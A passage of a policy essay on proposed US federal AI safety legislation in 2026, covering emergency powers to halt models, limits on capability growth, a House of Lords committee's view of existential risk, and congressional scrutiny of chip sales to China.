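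The last row shows that political argument had changed the options. The original FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte led in July, would have set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would let Washington block unsafe models but would also override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Three months later, none of the leading proposals overrode stronger state laws. With that change, Obernolte was no longer formally a sponsor of the revised FRONTIER Act, and any bill still needs Trump's signature.

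The proposals also differ over who should run the tests. Discussing an earlier plan, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argued that a testing requirement is only as strong as the agency behind it. It suggested that with about five frontier laboratories to inspect, government testers might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. The SAFE AI Act takes that route, and would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties.

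### Emergency powers by statute

A power to stop a company from releasing a product, or to limit how quickly it may improve one, would look extraordinary in most industries. But if Congress grants that power in a public statute, officials who use it will not be breaking any rules. Congress did much the same for export controls in 2018, giving officials powers they could use with little outside review. How much the new bills benefit citizens therefore depends on whether citizens can see the reasons for an order and whether a court can overturn it.

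*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes the SAFE AI Act's "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger, along with its provisions for due process and civil penalties. The power would belong to the commerce secretary, who cut off Fable and Mythos by letter in June. A statute would give him the clear legal basis that the June directive lacked, but it would improve little else unless it also required him to publish his evidence.

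The order in which the powers would begin is a problem. Hashim and colleagues report that the secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, while most of the act would take effect only after 18 months. During that time, he could stop a model before the routine standards for judging it, which would set out what a company had to prove, were in force.

The limits on growth in capabilities are central to the dispute. Under the draft, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation could require a developer to "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and to keep specified levels of human oversight. In effect, it could ban fully automated AI research. Most Americans think AI is moving too fast, and this is the first of the federal bills to regulate its speed. But Congress would vote only on whether limits may be set, and specialists at the center would then set them,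 unless the final text gives elected officials a say. Hansen and Nissenbaum would see a risk of technification in this arrangement, even though the law itself would be public.

### A refusal in the House of Lords

British legislators had already mostly rejected the claim that AI threatens human survival. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a House of Lords committee concluded in 2024, within months of the Bletchley summit, that existential fears were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from immediate issues. The committee named cyberattacks, child sexual abuse material, terrorist content and disinformation as more immediate security risks. It did not rule out a catastrophe, because dangerous capabilities might spread quickly and nobody had reliable early warning signs.

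The committee heard a claim that the prime minister had repeated in public, and accepted the part about security but not the part about survival. A year later, the government gave its renamed AI Security Institute priorities that overlapped with the committee's, including cyberattacks and child sexual abuse. The overlap may be a coincidence. A Lords committee can only make recommendations, and ministers continued to fund research into loss of control, a danger the committee had considered less pressing.

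### Which decisions the contest reaches

Public contest over AI has grown in the United States, and in some places it determines the outcome. The Trump administration has presented AI policy as a race that the country must win and has tried to remove rules it considers burdensome, but state legislatures have continued to pass AI laws, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes. Communities can also refuse data centres. Much of this pressure comes from arguments over jobs, electricity and children, and little of it from arguments over human survival. Survival is a larger concern in the federal bills, though legislators seem to have written them mainly in response to incidents that nobody could dismiss as speculation.

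Decisions about which models to release and which chips to sell have stayed largely with the executive. Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* that the White House set up a Super Intelligence Force in October under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. By early December it had told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month. Hashim and colleagues describe the licensing system in the MONITOR Act as, in effect, a formal version of what the administration already does. If they are right, the Act would set public rules for a practice that officials developed without Congress, which would still help anyone who wanted to challenge a decision.

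Congress has at least begun to question chip sales. In the first week of December, members of both parties questioned Nvidia's Jensen Huang about the diversion of its chips to China through a company called Megaspeed, which he said he had not known about. Hashim and colleagues report that Representative Brian Mast accused Huang of "very willful blindness", and that Senator Elizabeth Warren said afterwards that Huang had "demonstrably lied to Congress". The Senate Banking Committee is due to question Howard Lutnick on 17 December.

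Hearings can bring out facts and embarrass officials, but they don't change the rules on their own. Even if the new Congress passed the SAFE AI Act in its first month, January 2027, and Trump signed it at once, most of the act would not take effect until July 2028. In the meantime, the Super Intelligence Force could set another deadline without a vote.
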